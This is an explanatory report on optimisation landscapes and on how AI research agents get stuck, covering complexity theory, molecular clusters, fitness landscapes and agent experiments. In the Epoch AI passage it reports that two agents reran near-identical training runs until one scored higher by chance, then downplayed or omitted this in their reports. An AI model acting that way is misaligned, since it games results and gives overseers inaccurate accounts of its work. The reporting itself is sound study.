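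Algebra avoids the valley by solving the equations directly. Adding the first two equations cancels x₁ and x₂ and leaves x₃ ⊕ x₄ = 1. Substituting this into the third and fourth equations gives x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. The first equation then gives x₃ = 1, so x₄ = 0. This method is Gaussian elimination, which schools teach for ordinary equations. For 1,000 unknowns it needs at most about a billion elementary operations, while the search space has 2^1000 strings.

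Elimination works on the equations and never scores a candidate, so the landscape does not affect it. It is also unstable, so Gamarnik's argument does not apply to it. If the second equation required a 1 instead of a 0, the solution would change from 1110 to 0011, which differs in three of the four bits.

Researchers had mostly treated XOR-SAT as an oddity that is easy to solve only because of its algebra. Li and Schramm found a second exception that doesn't depend on algebra, the problem of finding the shortest path between two points in a random network. Two nearly shortest paths share either almost all their links or almost none, yet standard algorithms find the shortest path quickly. Li and Schramm also point out that the usual proofs rule out only stable algorithms that almost never fail. A stable algorithm that succeeds most of the time may still exist, and for shortest paths one does.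 A follow-up two months later ruled out such algorithms for some problems, including the one about unconnected nodes.

These examples give some theoretical support to the view that AI systems find distant solutions. A language model that recognises hidden equations can switch to elimination in one move, however rugged the landscape is. But when there is no structure to recognise, the model faces the same limits as any other search method.

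### What the results of 2026 change

Complexity theory studies the limits on searchers that can read the whole problem. Its central question, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly find a solution to every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If P = NP, and the search algorithm were fast enough to use in practice, a computer could find the global optimum of any landscape whose score it can compute quickly, however rugged.

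Until October 2026, many theorists assumed much more than P ≠ NP. One such assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A strong version of it said that no method improves substantially on trying all 2^n combinations when each condition can involve enough variables. The original hypothesis is false, and the strong version implies it, so the strong version is false too. Structure can therefore shorten the search through these combinations far more than most experts thought possible.

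Many other limits on search rested on these hypotheses. One was that no method finds a group of k mutual friends in a large network much faster than trying every group of k. These limits have lost their support, but Computational Complexity notes that they may still be true. The new algorithm also doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. The best exact methods, which get their speed from the problem's structure, still take roughly 2^n steps for n cities. For 20 cities, that is about a million steps multiplied by a smaller factor, compared with 2.4 × 10^18 possible routes.

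The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, by contrast, limits what a fast search method can guarantee. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, reproduces a short statement of the conjecture by Dana Moshkovitz. The conjecture concerns equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = b, with arithmetic modulo a large prime number. If all the equations can hold at once, the problem is easy, because choosing a value for one variable fixes every variable linked to it. But if only 99% of them can hold, this shortcut fails, and finding values that satisfy even 1% is NP-hard, which means that a fast method would prove P = NP.

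This affects Max Cut, for example, where the task is to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a noticeably higher percentage on every network. The same limit applies to research agents, because a language model running for a realistic time is a fast method in this sense.

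Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains another new limit. The determinant and the permanent of an n × n table of numbers each combine n! products, one for every way of pairing rows with columns. Half of the determinant's products have a minus sign, and those signs make a shortcut possible. The permanent has no minus signs, and Anthropic's proof shows that no method that only adds and multiplies can compute it with a comparable shortcut. P versus NP concerns every possible program and remains open. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026), Fortnow predicts that P ≠ NP but does not expect to live to see a proof.

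### Worst cases and typical problems

All these hardness results concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast method fails on some instances of an NP-hard problem, but those instances may be rare or artificial. Gamarnik illustrates how much easier random instances can be with the problem of finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances among N people. In the worst case, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a group within a factor of N^0.99 of the largest. If each pair knows each other with probability one half, a very simple method finds a group about half as large as the largest.

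Difficulty also varies among random problems. In random 3-SAT, it depends on the number of conditions per variable. Solutions almost always exist when this number is below about 4.26 and almost never when it is above. In experiments, running times peaked sharply near this value.

According to lecture notes from MIT, computers often solve practical SAT problems very efficiently, although some still take exponential time. The standard solvers guess values until they hit a contradiction, then work out which guesses caused it and add a condition that excludes that combination. In theory, the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis is better in the worst case, but Fortnow expects no version of it will ever beat these solvers in practice.

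Fortnow also thinks that, apart from breaking codes, few real-world problems are left that would need P = NP. This is his impression rather than a measured result, and it applies best where a computer can calculate the score from a complete description of the problem. A research agent looking for a better training method or a new drug usually has no such description and has to run an experiment to learn each score. Its task is much closer to black-box optimisation, where only a good prior guess about the landscape can avoid the need to cover the space.

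## How rugged real problems are

Local improvement is enough only if small steps lead to good solutions from most starting points. Researchers have measured a few landscapes closely enough to check this, and the answer varies greatly among them.

### Tours that resemble one another

Boese, Kahng and Muddu (1994), in *A New Adaptive Multi-Start Technique for Combinatorial Global Optimizations*, studied the travelling salesman problem with 100 cities placed at random in a square. They changed a tour by removing two links and reconnecting the two pieces the other way round. They improved 2,500 random tours until no such change could shorten them, and reached 2,500 different local optima.

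Boese and colleagues measured the distance between two tours by counting the links in one that the other lacks. Two random tours of 100 cities differ in almost 98 links on average. Every local optimum differed from the best one in at most 48 links, and fewer than one in 10^60 of all possible tours lie that close to it. Among these optima, shorter tours also tended to be closer to all the others, and the best was near the centre. The researchers call this arrangement a "big valley" because they picture short tours as low ground. They found the same pattern with 500 cities, and a looser form of it in the problem of cutting a network into two equal halves.

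Separate climbs probably find many of the same links because a link between two close cities is useful in almost any short tour. A search can use this overlap by starting new climbs from the best tours found so far instead of from random ones. This matters more as problems grow, because on large problems nearly all climbs from random starts end at local optima of average quality.

Many modern programs work similarly. When they reach a local optimum, they "kick" the tour by changing four links at once, improve it again and keep the result unless it is longer. Ochoa and Veerapen (2017), in *Mapping the Global Structure of TSP Fitness Landscapes*, ran such a program 1,000 times on each of a range of problems with up to about 1,500 cities. Each run stopped after 10,000 kicks in a row without improvement. Most of the problems had several valleys, or *funnels*, which are groups of local optima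 from which a series of improving kicks leads to the same lowest point. A kick easily gets a search out of a local optimum but seldom out of the bottom of a funnel, which helps explain why these programs find very good tours quickly but still often miss the best one. The big valley is not universal. *EB-GLS* (2017) confirms it for a standard problem with 532 cities but not for one with 2,319.

### A cluster of 38 atoms

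Chemists face a similar problem when they look for the arrangement of atoms with the lowest energy. In the Lennard-Jones model, two atoms at distance r contribute

4ε[(σ/r)^12 − (σ/r)^6]

to the total, where ε and σ set the units of energy and length. The first term pushes atoms apart when they are very close, and the second pulls them together.

The best known arrangement of 38 atoms is a truncated octahedron, stacked like a small piece of crystal, with an energy of −173.93. The second best is an incomplete icosahedron, at −173.25. Doye, Miller and Wales (1998) showed in *The double-funnel energy landscape of the 38-atom Lennard-Jones cluster* that the two lie at the bottom of separate funnels. They assigned 446 of 6,000 sampled local optima to the icosahedron's funnel and only 47 to the octahedron's. Disordered arrangements, where most searches begin, also look more like the icosahedron.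 The easiest route they found from the icosahedron to the octahedron climbs about 3.5 units and passes through the disordered region, where a search can move into a vast number of other structures.

A search that ends at the icosahedron has reached 99.6% of the best energy. That would be good enough for someone who only wanted a low energy, but a chemist looking for the most stable structure would have the wrong answer. Whether local search is enough therefore depends partly on how much the last fraction of a per cent matters.

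### Basin-hopping

Wales and Doye (1997), in *Global Optimization by Basin-Hopping and the Lowest Energy Structures of Lennard-Jones Clusters*, describe a method that combines local search with random jumps:

1. Place the atoms at random inside a sphere.
2. Move them downhill until the energy stops falling, and record this local optimum.
3. Shift every coordinate of every atom by a random amount, up to about 0.4σ.
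4. Move downhill again to a local optimum, which may be the old one or a new one.
5. Accept the new optimum if its energy is lower. If its energy is higher, apply the annealing rule with the temperature fixed at 0.8, which accepts a rise of one unit 29% of the time. Then return to step 3.

The method in effect gives every arrangement X the energy of the local optimum below it:

Ẽ(X) = the energy reached by going downhill from X

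This turns each basin into a flat terrace. The global optimum stays where it was, but the ridges between neighbouring basins disappear, so the search can cross at any point along the boundary.

Basin-hopping found the 38-atom octahedron in four of five 5,000-step runs. For the 75-atom cluster, only four of 100 runs found the best known structure, a decahedron, and those four happened to start in the right region. The other 96 ended at the best icosahedral structure and never left its funnel. At this rate, a 95% chance of finding the decahedron requires 74 runs, or about 370,000 descents.

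Knowledge of the problem helped far more than extra runs. Wales and Doye could often find a difficult structure in just 200 steps by starting from the best cluster with one atom more or fewer. They also report that researchers first found 93% of the best known structures in this size range, including the 38-atom octahedron, by using physical principles to build candidates or narrow the search. This supports the argument that prior knowledge makes distant solutions reachable, although here the knowledge came from people.

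Even a long-standing best solution may not be the global optimum. Wales and Doye listed an energy of −543.643 for the 98-atom Lennard-Jones cluster. Leary (1999), in *New Tetrahedral Global Minimum for the 98-atom Lennard-Jones Cluster*, used a variant of basin-hopping to find a lower-energy structure, at −543.665, built around a tetrahedron. Anyone using the older value as a reference would have wrongly concluded that a search that reached it had found the global minimum.

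### Many peaks, many ways up

Biologists can measure almost every solution in a small search space, which chemists and route planners cannot do. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues edited nine DNA letters in an *E. coli* gene. The letters encode three amino acids of DHFR, an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. Nine positions with four possible letters each give 262,144 variants. They grew the bacteria with the antibiotic and calculated the fitness of 261,382 variants from how common each one was before and after this growth.

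About 93% of the variants did not work. Papkou and colleagues excluded the non-working variants whose neighbours also did not work, then analysed the largest connected group of those left, which has 135,178 variants. It contains 514 peaks, most of them worse than the natural gene. But when they simulated a million populations, each moving uphill one letter at a time from a random variant, 76.5% reached one of the 74 high peaks.

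On average, two of the 514 peaks differ in 6.67 letters, about the same as two random variants (6.61), so the peaks do not form a big valley. The climbs succeed instead because all the high peaks have one of two similar amino acids at the same position. In 78% of the successful climbs, the population acquired one of these first, after which many uphill routes remained open. Following the score led to the right region early, whereas in the 38-atom cluster it tends to lead to the wrong one.

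Populations climbing this landscape by local search reliably reach a high peak, but which one they reach still depends on chance. A thousand climbs from the same variant typically ended at about 30 different high peaks.

DHFR is a favourable case. In *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, Li and Zhang (2025) repeated the simulation on DHFR and five other measured landscapes. The share of climbs that reached the top 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%. They also corrected a claim by Papkou and colleagues that DHFR has about as many peaks as a landscape with random scores. DHFR has between 9% and 35% as many, depending on which variants' scores are shuffled for the comparison.

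In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026) measured much more rugged landscapes. They varied eight letters in the short stretches of DNA where three proteins (CRP, Fis and IHF) bind to control genes. They count a peak as high if its sequence controls the gene more strongly than a natural sequence does, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the others in this table.

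| Landscape | Peaks | Share of peaks that are high | Climbs that end at a high peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHFR, connected group | 514 | 14% | 76.5% |
| DHFR, all measured variants | 4,055 | 14% | 69.1% |
| Fluorescent protein | 75 | 13% | 32.4% |
| CRP binding site | 2,154 | 2.8% | 10% |
| Fis binding site | 2,312 | 7.4% | 15% |
| IHF binding site | 2,453 | 8.1% | 13% |

The binding-site landscapes have about as many peaks as they would if their scores were shuffled at random. Some of these peaks may not be real, since between a third and a half of the sequences are missing and measurement errors can create false ones. Despite the many peaks, climbs reached high ones almost three times as often as on the shuffled landscapes. Occasional downhill steps also helped. In simulated populations of only 100 bacteria, where harmful mutations sometimes spread by chance, success rose to between 18%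 and 21%.

The number of peaks alone is a poor guide to how well climbs will do. The fluorescent protein has the fewest peaks in the table, but climbs on it did much worse than on DHFR. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews why. A search may be unlikely to take an uphill path to a good peak even when one exists. On a large random landscape with four letters per position, an average of 52.8% of all sequences have an uphill path to any given peak. Yet Li and Zhang found that only about a quarter of climbs on random landscapes reach the top 14% of peaks, because each sequence also has uphill paths to many worse peaks.

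Local search can also fail on a landscape with no inferior peaks if the climb is too long. Srivastava and colleagues cite an artificial landscape with a single peak and 120 positions, on which a population taking one step every second would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the top. Nobody knows whether such landscapes are common in nature, but the example shows that a long run of small improvements doesn't prove that the best solution is near.

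### Why gradient descent works on neural networks

Training neural networks is the most successful use of local search in AI. Gradient descent calculates how changing each weight would affect the loss, a measure of the network's errors, and then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. The loss landscape has many hills and valleys, but the training of large networks seldom gets stuck at a poor solution.

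A network with only two weights shows part of the reason. Suppose it multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and should return 1 when the input is 1. Its loss is

L = (w₁w₂ − 1)²

The slope is zero at w₁ = w₂ = 0, but a small random push is enough to escape because the loss falls if both weights rise together. If w₂ were fixed at 0, no change to w₁ would help. The second weight makes escape possible, and it also turns the solution into a curve of solutions, since any pair with w₁w₂ = 1 has zero loss.

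Large networks have millions or billions of weights. A point is a trap only if the loss rises in every direction, and with so many directions, the loss usually falls in at least one. Networks with more weights than they need to fit their training data also have enormous connected sets of good solutions. Researchers have found curves of low loss that connect separately trained networks.

Research agents may get trapped more easily than gradient descent does when it trains neural networks. Gradient descent finds the slope for every weight with about as much computation as a few evaluations. An agent would need at least 15 experiments to estimate the slope for 14 numerical settings, and a choice between two algorithms has no slope. Engineers have also spent decades designing networks that are easy to train, and training does get stuck on small or badly designed ones.

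Gradient descent also searches only the weights of a given design. Adjusting the weights of a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, will never turn it into a transformer, the design behind today's language models. The researchers who invented the transformer were searching a different landscape, made up of possible designs, and we can infer little about how rugged it is from how easily networks train.

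### Distance depends on the moves

Every measurement in this section depends on a neighbour rule. Two DHFR variants can be nine steps apart if a step changes one DNA letter, but at most three if it replaces an amino acid. Evolution mostly has to change one DNA letter at a time. Changing methionine (ATG) to tryptophan (TGG), for example, takes two mutations, and the intermediate protein may not work. Srivastava and colleagues warn that studies which ignore this make high peaks look easier to reach than they are.

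Allowing more moves can open detours around a valley, but it also opens more uphill paths that miss the highest peak. In one set of model landscapes that Srivastava and colleagues discuss, allowing more letters at each position increased the number of uphill paths to the highest peak but reduced their share of all uphill paths.

The choice of moves matters even more for programs. Suppose a 5,000-character program plans routes by local search, and an exact method would work better. Someone who could change only one character at a time might need thousands of edits, and almost every version along the way would fail to run. A language model can make the same change in response to one sentence, such as "Replace the local search with an exact method." The search no longer has to cross a valley of broken programs, because the model never has to test them.

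The larger move alone does not make the search easy. The program has about 470,000 neighbours that differ in one character, while a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 ten-word instructions, most of them useless. The model's knowledge makes a few useful instructions likely. A natural measure of distance for such a searcher is how improbable a proposal is under the model, regardless of how much code it changes. This distance varies with the model, the prompt and the history of the run.

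### What counts as a distant solution

A claim that an AI system found a "distant" solution is incomplete without a measure of distance. AlphaEvolve's matrix scheme is distant if measured by its algebra, but not by the edits that led to it. The new object detector on Mars-Bench has distant code, though its idea is not distant. When Dana Moshkovitz called the code in the Unique Games proof completely new, she was judging its distance from what specialists knew. It might have been a shorter step for a model trained on a wide range of work from other fields.

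The opposite claim, that agents find only nearby solutions, can become true by definition. If "nearby" means whatever a model is likely to propose, then anything it finds within a reasonable number of attempts was nearby. Evidence can settle the dispute only if researchers choose the measure of distance before the run, without reference to what the agent finds. They can then measure how often the agent reaches a known better principle. Reference solutions make this test possible even when nobody can map the whole landscape.

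### Why nobody has mapped research

Small parts of the research landscape can be mapped. *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (2025) plots 2,511 local optima for a single machine learning decision, the choice of which variables a program should use to classify credit applications. A complete map of nine design choices with four options each would require 262,144 experiments, the same as the number of DHFR variants. At five minutes per experiment, this would take about two and a half years on one processor, or nine days on 100.

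The number of experiments grows too fast for this kind of mapping to go much further. Mapping eighteen such choices would take about 650,000 years on one processor. Open-ended research also lacks the list of options that a map requires, because the most valuable principle may be one nobody has thought of. The scores are uncertain too, since a first test may be weak evidence of what an idea could achieve after more work.

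The routes that agents take are a poor guide to the whole landscape because they show only the improvements that the agents found, as with the dense and sparse tasks in FML-bench. *Scientific discovery as a combinatorial optimisation problem* notes that researchers typically know only a tiny fraction of a landscape, and that its effective structure depends on the possible moves. Each new language model changes those moves, so even an accurate map of one model's landscape could be wrong for the next model.

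## Whether the failure lies in finding ideas, choosing them or developing them

An agent can miss a better solution because it never finds the principle behind it, finds the principle but drops it, or keeps the principle but cannot develop it into a good candidate. A graph of the best score looks the same in all three cases. Any of them could explain the narrowing that Redko and colleagues observed, as well as the narrowing in the AGENT4SCI runs.

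To succeed, an agent has to get through every step:

P(success) = P(propose) × P(keep, once proposed) × P(develop, once kept)

Suppose an agent proposes the right principle in 20% of its runs, keeps it in half of those, and develops it well in half of the runs where it keeps it. It then succeeds in 5% of runs. If it always proposed the principle, it would still succeed in only 25%. Researchers can test the later steps by telling an agent the principle. The probability that it proposes the principle is then close to 1, so most of the remaining failures must come from dropping the principle or developing it badly.

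### Telling a stuck search from a finished one

Ran and colleagues carried out this experiment in October 2026. They first needed a way to tell whether a search was stuck or had simply finished, so they chose three kinds of problem for which good solutions were already known:

- **Molecules.** The system looks for a molecule that is drug-like, easy to make and active against one protein but not against two others. The maximum score is 5, and the best known molecule scores 4.699. Each run has 5,000 evaluations.
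- **Networks.** The system picks five nodes from a residence-hall network of 217, so that their average state follows the average of the whole network. There are 3.8 billion possible choices, and the reference is a published set. Each run has 10,850 evaluations.
- **Kernels.** The system writes programs for four operations that large language models use. The reference is an expert's kernel, timed on the same graphics processor. Each run has 200 evaluations.

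Most runs used ExLLM, an evolutionary system that keeps notes on what has worked. Its proposals came from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen3.5-35B, with the older GPT-4o for comparison. The remaining runs used three other systems, including PiEvo, which maintains an explicit list of principles.

Ran and colleagues speak of *collapse* when a search has settled on a few principles although much better solutions exist. They find strong support for it only if a run meets all three of these conditions:

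| Condition | Molecules | Network | Kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap to the reference | Best score below 4.3 | Error at least twice the reference's | At least twice as slow as the expert's |
| Few surviving principles | At most 3 effective scaffolds in the top 50 | At most about 32 effective nodes in the top 50 sets | At most 2 effective methods in the fastest 10 |
| Long plateau, starting with at least 30% of the budget left | Later gains of at most 0.01 | Later error reduction of at most 1% | Later gains of at most 10% of the remaining gap |

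The word "effective" refers to a count that gives rare principles little weight. If pᵢ is the share of the surviving candidates that follow principle i, the effective count is

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If 49 of 50 molecules have one scaffold and the other molecule has a different one, the shares are 0.98 and 0.02, and N is about 1.1. An even split gives an N of 2. For the network, where each candidate is a set of five nodes, the same formula measures how many nodes the best sets use.

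If a run has a large gap but meets only one of the other two conditions, it usually counts as limited support. A run close to the reference never counts as collapsed, however narrow its search becomes.

### Results from 161 runs

| Problem | Runs | Strong support | Limited support | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 40 | 23 | 13 | 4 |
| Network | 25 | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| Kernels | 96 | 53 | 18 | 25 |
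| Total | 161 | 89 (55.3%) | 37 (23.0%) | 35 (21.7%) |

Support was strong or limited in 78.3% of the runs. Collapse was about equally common in the three domains, so it is probably not specific to chemistry or programming.

Candidates often still looked varied after the search had narrowed to a few scaffolds. For the four main models, the best 50 molecules in a run had around 40 effective scaffolds at the start and between 1.2 and 2.6 at the end. Yet those final molecules still differed from one another by about 0.5 on a standard 0-to-1 measure of chemical difference. GPT-4o was an extreme case, with new molecules making up about 83% of its proposals, compared with 33% for GPT-5.4, but the ten best molecules in every GPT-4o run sharing a single scaffold.

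On the network problem, some of the narrowing was visible in ExLLM's own notes. In one run, DeepSeek wrote that every solution must come from a "whitelist" of eight nodes. Taken literally, this rule would have cut the number of possible choices from 3.8 billion to 56.

Two control problems show that narrowing can be harmless. One was a social network of 62 dolphins, small enough to check every set of four. The runs also narrowed to a small pool of nodes, but each model's results were on average within 5% of the true optimum. The other was RMSNorm, a simple operation on a graphics processor. All 25 ExLLM runs produced kernels more than twice as fast as the expert's, and 24 of them ended with at most two effective methods. None of the runs on either problem counted as collapsed under the three conditions.

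### How far to trust the diagnosis

The 55.3% figure is more informative than the 78.3% figure because a run can count as limited support without any sign of narrowing. Four Qwen runs on the residence-hall network were counted this way even though Qwen kept using a wide range of nodes.

The cut-offs are also partly arbitrary. One run missed strong support because it had 3.01 effective scaffolds instead of 3, and another because its plateau began with 29.5% of the budget left instead of 30%. Ran and colleagues tested other cut-offs on the 82 ExLLM kernel runs that produced enough working programs to assess. With the standard cut-offs, 49 had collapsed. Requiring half the budget to remain at the start of the plateau lowers the number to 36, while requiring only a fifth raises it to 55. Changing the permitted number of methods hardly affects it. Collapse therefore remains common under all the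 cut-offs tested, though its exact rate varies.

Measuring narrowness among the best candidates is also difficult because a search could try many principles, reject most of them for good reasons and still look narrow. For kernels, however, Ran and colleagues repeated the count using the 20 most recent working programs instead of the ten fastest and still found 46 collapsed runs, so the proposals had narrowed too.

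The reference for molecules raises a different doubt, because it is the best result from 100 earlier runs of ExLLM. It shows that a system of this kind can reach 4.699, but comparing a single run with the best of 100 is a demanding test. If one run in 100 finds the best molecule, most of the others may look collapsed, even though someone who did all 100 runs would have the molecule. The expert kernels are a better test of whether a system can reach a principle that people have found.

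Results on kernels also varied greatly between models. Out of 20 runs per model, 17 collapsed with GPT-5.4, 15 with Qwen, 10 with DeepSeek and 6 with Claude Sonnet 5. On one of the four operations, Sonnet's kernels were on average faster than the expert's, while GPT-5.4's were 28 times slower. None of these models was the strongest available in October 2026, so the overall rate is weak evidence about the best agents.

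### More varied proposals

The usual response to a plateau is diversity injection, making proposals more varied in the hope that one leads somewhere better. Ran and colleagues tried five forms of it on the molecule problem. They raised the language model's temperature, which makes its word choices more random. They also had the model write some molecules without basing them on earlier ones, let it search the literature and chemical databases, and had two models propose molecules together. The fifth form was MCCE, a system that combines several models and trains one of them during the run.

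| Change to ExLLM | Runs | Strong support for collapse | Average best score | Share of proposals that were new | Effective scaffolds at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 16 | 4.03 | 27% | 1.9 |
| Some proposals without parents | 20 | 14 | 4.05 | 26% | 2.4 |
| Higher temperature | 15 | 8 | 4.09 | 40% | 1.8 |
| Literature and database search | 20 | 9 | 4.11 | 30% | 4.7 |
| Two models | 5 | 4 | 4.17 | 64% | 1.3 |
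| MCCE (a separate system) | 5 | 0 | 4.29 | 66% | 1.7 |

Of the 65 runs with diversity injection, 53.8% still showed strong support for collapse and another 20% showed limited support. Ran and colleagues conclude that the benefits are limited and inconsistent. The 53.8% rate is a real reduction from the 80% for ExLLM without any change, and literature search roughly halved the number of collapsed runs, but the scores hardly improved. Only four of the 65 runs scored above 4.6, and eight of the 17 in which collapse was not established still finished below 4.3.

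GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash together produced more than twice as many new molecules as ExLLM usually does, but their best molecules had fewer scaffolds. The system selects by score, so the extra variety is lost if the new molecules score lower than the existing ones. The pair also did no better than GPT-4o alone, which averaged 4.19.

All these changes applied from the start of a run, so the experiment shows whether diversity can prevent a search from getting stuck, but not whether it can rescue one that is already stuck.

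### Good ideas with weak first versions

A search can also find a better principle and then do little to develop it. To see how often this happens, Ran and colleagues examined 80 kernel runs and found 186 occasions when a run tried a new method after its first one. They compared the first kernel built on each new method with the run's fastest kernel so far, then counted how many more kernels the run built on that method.

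| First kernel on the new method | Occasions | Further kernels (median) | Never tried again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than the best so far | 73 | 59 | 3% |
| Up to twice as slow | 69 | 5 | 23% |
| More than twice as slow | 44 | 1 | 36% |

The pattern also holds among methods that appeared with at least 50 evaluations left, so a lack of time does not explain it.

Neglecting these methods can do harm because a good method may start with a slow kernel, as the expert's own method usually did. It accounts for 18 of the 186 occasions, and on 16 of them its first kernel was slower than the run's best so far. On nine of those 16, it eventually produced the fastest kernel of the run. In one run with Claude Sonnet 5, the first kernel using the method was almost four times slower than the best so far, but the model wrote 63 more and finished well ahead of the expert. In a DeepSeek run, the first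 kernel was almost twice as slow as the best so far, and the model gave up on the method after one more.

The comparison does not establish that the neglected methods would have succeeded if the models had kept developing them. A poor first kernel may also mean that the model cannot write that type of kernel well, in which case it is sensible to drop the method. Many runs also seem never to have reached this point. Of the 18 occasions, 16 came from runs with Sonnet and two from runs with DeepSeek. In the 40 runs with GPT-5.4 and Qwen, the expert's method never appeared as a later idea.

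A related problem is continuing in a direction after it has stopped being useful, as PiEvo did in one molecule run. PiEvo revises its list of principles when results differ from what its statistical model predicts. In this run, 90% of its last 1,000 attempts were molecules built around large rings, though the best score had stopped rising at 3.9. The results were as poor as the model predicted, so they were unlikely to trigger a revision. The run looked varied when measured by scaffold, because many different scaffolds contain a large ring.

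### Naming the better principle

Ran and colleagues then gave ExLLM the principle behind the reference solution. For molecules, the hint recommended a particular chemical family with a small ring containing sulphur or another suitable atom, without naming a molecule. Some runs received it from the start and others after 40% of the budget. These are the average best scores:

| Model | No hint | Hint at 40% | Hint from the start |
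|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.00 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.98 | 4.49 | 4.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.05 | 4.02 | 4.26 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.09 | 3.99 | 4.02 |

With the hint, every DeepSeek run reached the score of the best known molecule. DeepSeek could evidently develop the principle, and had failed only to find it or stay with it. Sonnet improved almost as much. Qwen got the same hint but did slightly worse, so finding the principle cannot have been its only obstacle.

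Whether a model can use a principle seems to depend on the combination of model and problem, not simply on the model's strength. On the residence-hall network, a hint to combine nodes with different roles cut the average error of Qwen, a weaker model, by 53%, DeepSeek's by 33% and GPT-5.4's by 27%, while Sonnet did not improve.

Kernels were the hardest case. Ran and colleagues compared three kinds of hint. The first was a general warning that the search had probably settled too early and that the model should try a fundamentally different way to divide up the computation. The second named the expert's method, and the third also outlined how to implement it. They gave each hint either at the start or once the search had visibly narrowed. A run counts as better or worse if its speed changed by more than about 5%.

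| Hint | When | Better | Worse | Little change | Average speed relative to no hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Start | 28 | 12 | 8 | 1.17 |
| Method named | Start | 14 | 21 | 11 | 0.83 |
| Method and outline | Start | 20 | 15 | 11 | 1.07 |
| General warning | After narrowing | 12 | 10 | 19 | 1.11 |
| Method named | After narrowing | 13 | 9 | 19 | 1.01 |
| Method and outline | After narrowing | 16 | 8 | 17 | 0.99 |

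Naming the right method at the start made the final kernels slower on average, and the vague warning worked best. This may be because the expert's method is difficult to implement, so a model that commits to it early uses its 200 evaluations on kernels it cannot write well. A model given only the warning could look for a different method within its abilities. Even the best of these effects is small compared with the gap to the expert, whose kernels were between 22 and 38 times faster than GPT-5.4's. For most models, a lack of ideas explains only part of the difficulty with kernels.

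The molecule hints may make finding ideas look more important than it is. They came from someone who had seen the answer, and they specified the type of ring and the kind of group to attach to it. An agent that thought of the same chemical family by itself would not know it was the right one, and might drop it after a few poor molecules.

### Rediscovering a human method

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a similar comparison on a real research problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results of the group's InnovationEval, in which an agent tries to match an invention from a recent paper that it has never seen. The invention was self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a late-stage training method in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 for a new training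 technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it slowed training considerably, and the figure fell to 15% when training times were equal. The technique also seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all. When progress stalled, both agents repeated almost identical training runs until one scored higher by chance, then downplayed or omitted this in their reports.

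Newer models provided an accidental test of the later steps, because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but still scored below the original. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments, just as many of the right ideas for kernels were dropped when their first versions were weak. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper, but the model still did not match the published score.

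The supplied paper is the most informative part of the experiment, because an agent that falls short even when given the whole method has a problem with execution, which a wider search would not fix. But this is a single task, and people published SDPO because it worked, so the comparison leaves out the many human attempts that failed. Fable 5 may also be an unfair example, since Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

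### Committing too early

Kirgis and colleagues studied research that has no single score to improve. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the language model and further money for experiments.

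The agents did well at finding ideas. Both graders said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents also reviewed the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without technical help. But the finished papers received 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents went wrong when choosing between their ideas. They tested ambitious hypotheses on small data sets, many of them artificial or picked by hand, and treated a negative result as final. In the personas project, the agent had planned to spend up to 42 hours comparing three methods, but settled on one after five hours, when a quick test of that method gave some positive results. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model could not solve the problem. Viet Nguyen, who graded the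 paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

A few weak experiments can easily eliminate a good idea. If an experiment has a 40% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that abandons any hypothesis that fails its first test will discard 60% of its correct hypotheses. Both agents began with their boldest ideas, so this way of testing left them with the least interesting ones.

The agents could have other AI systems review their drafts, and these reviewers identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

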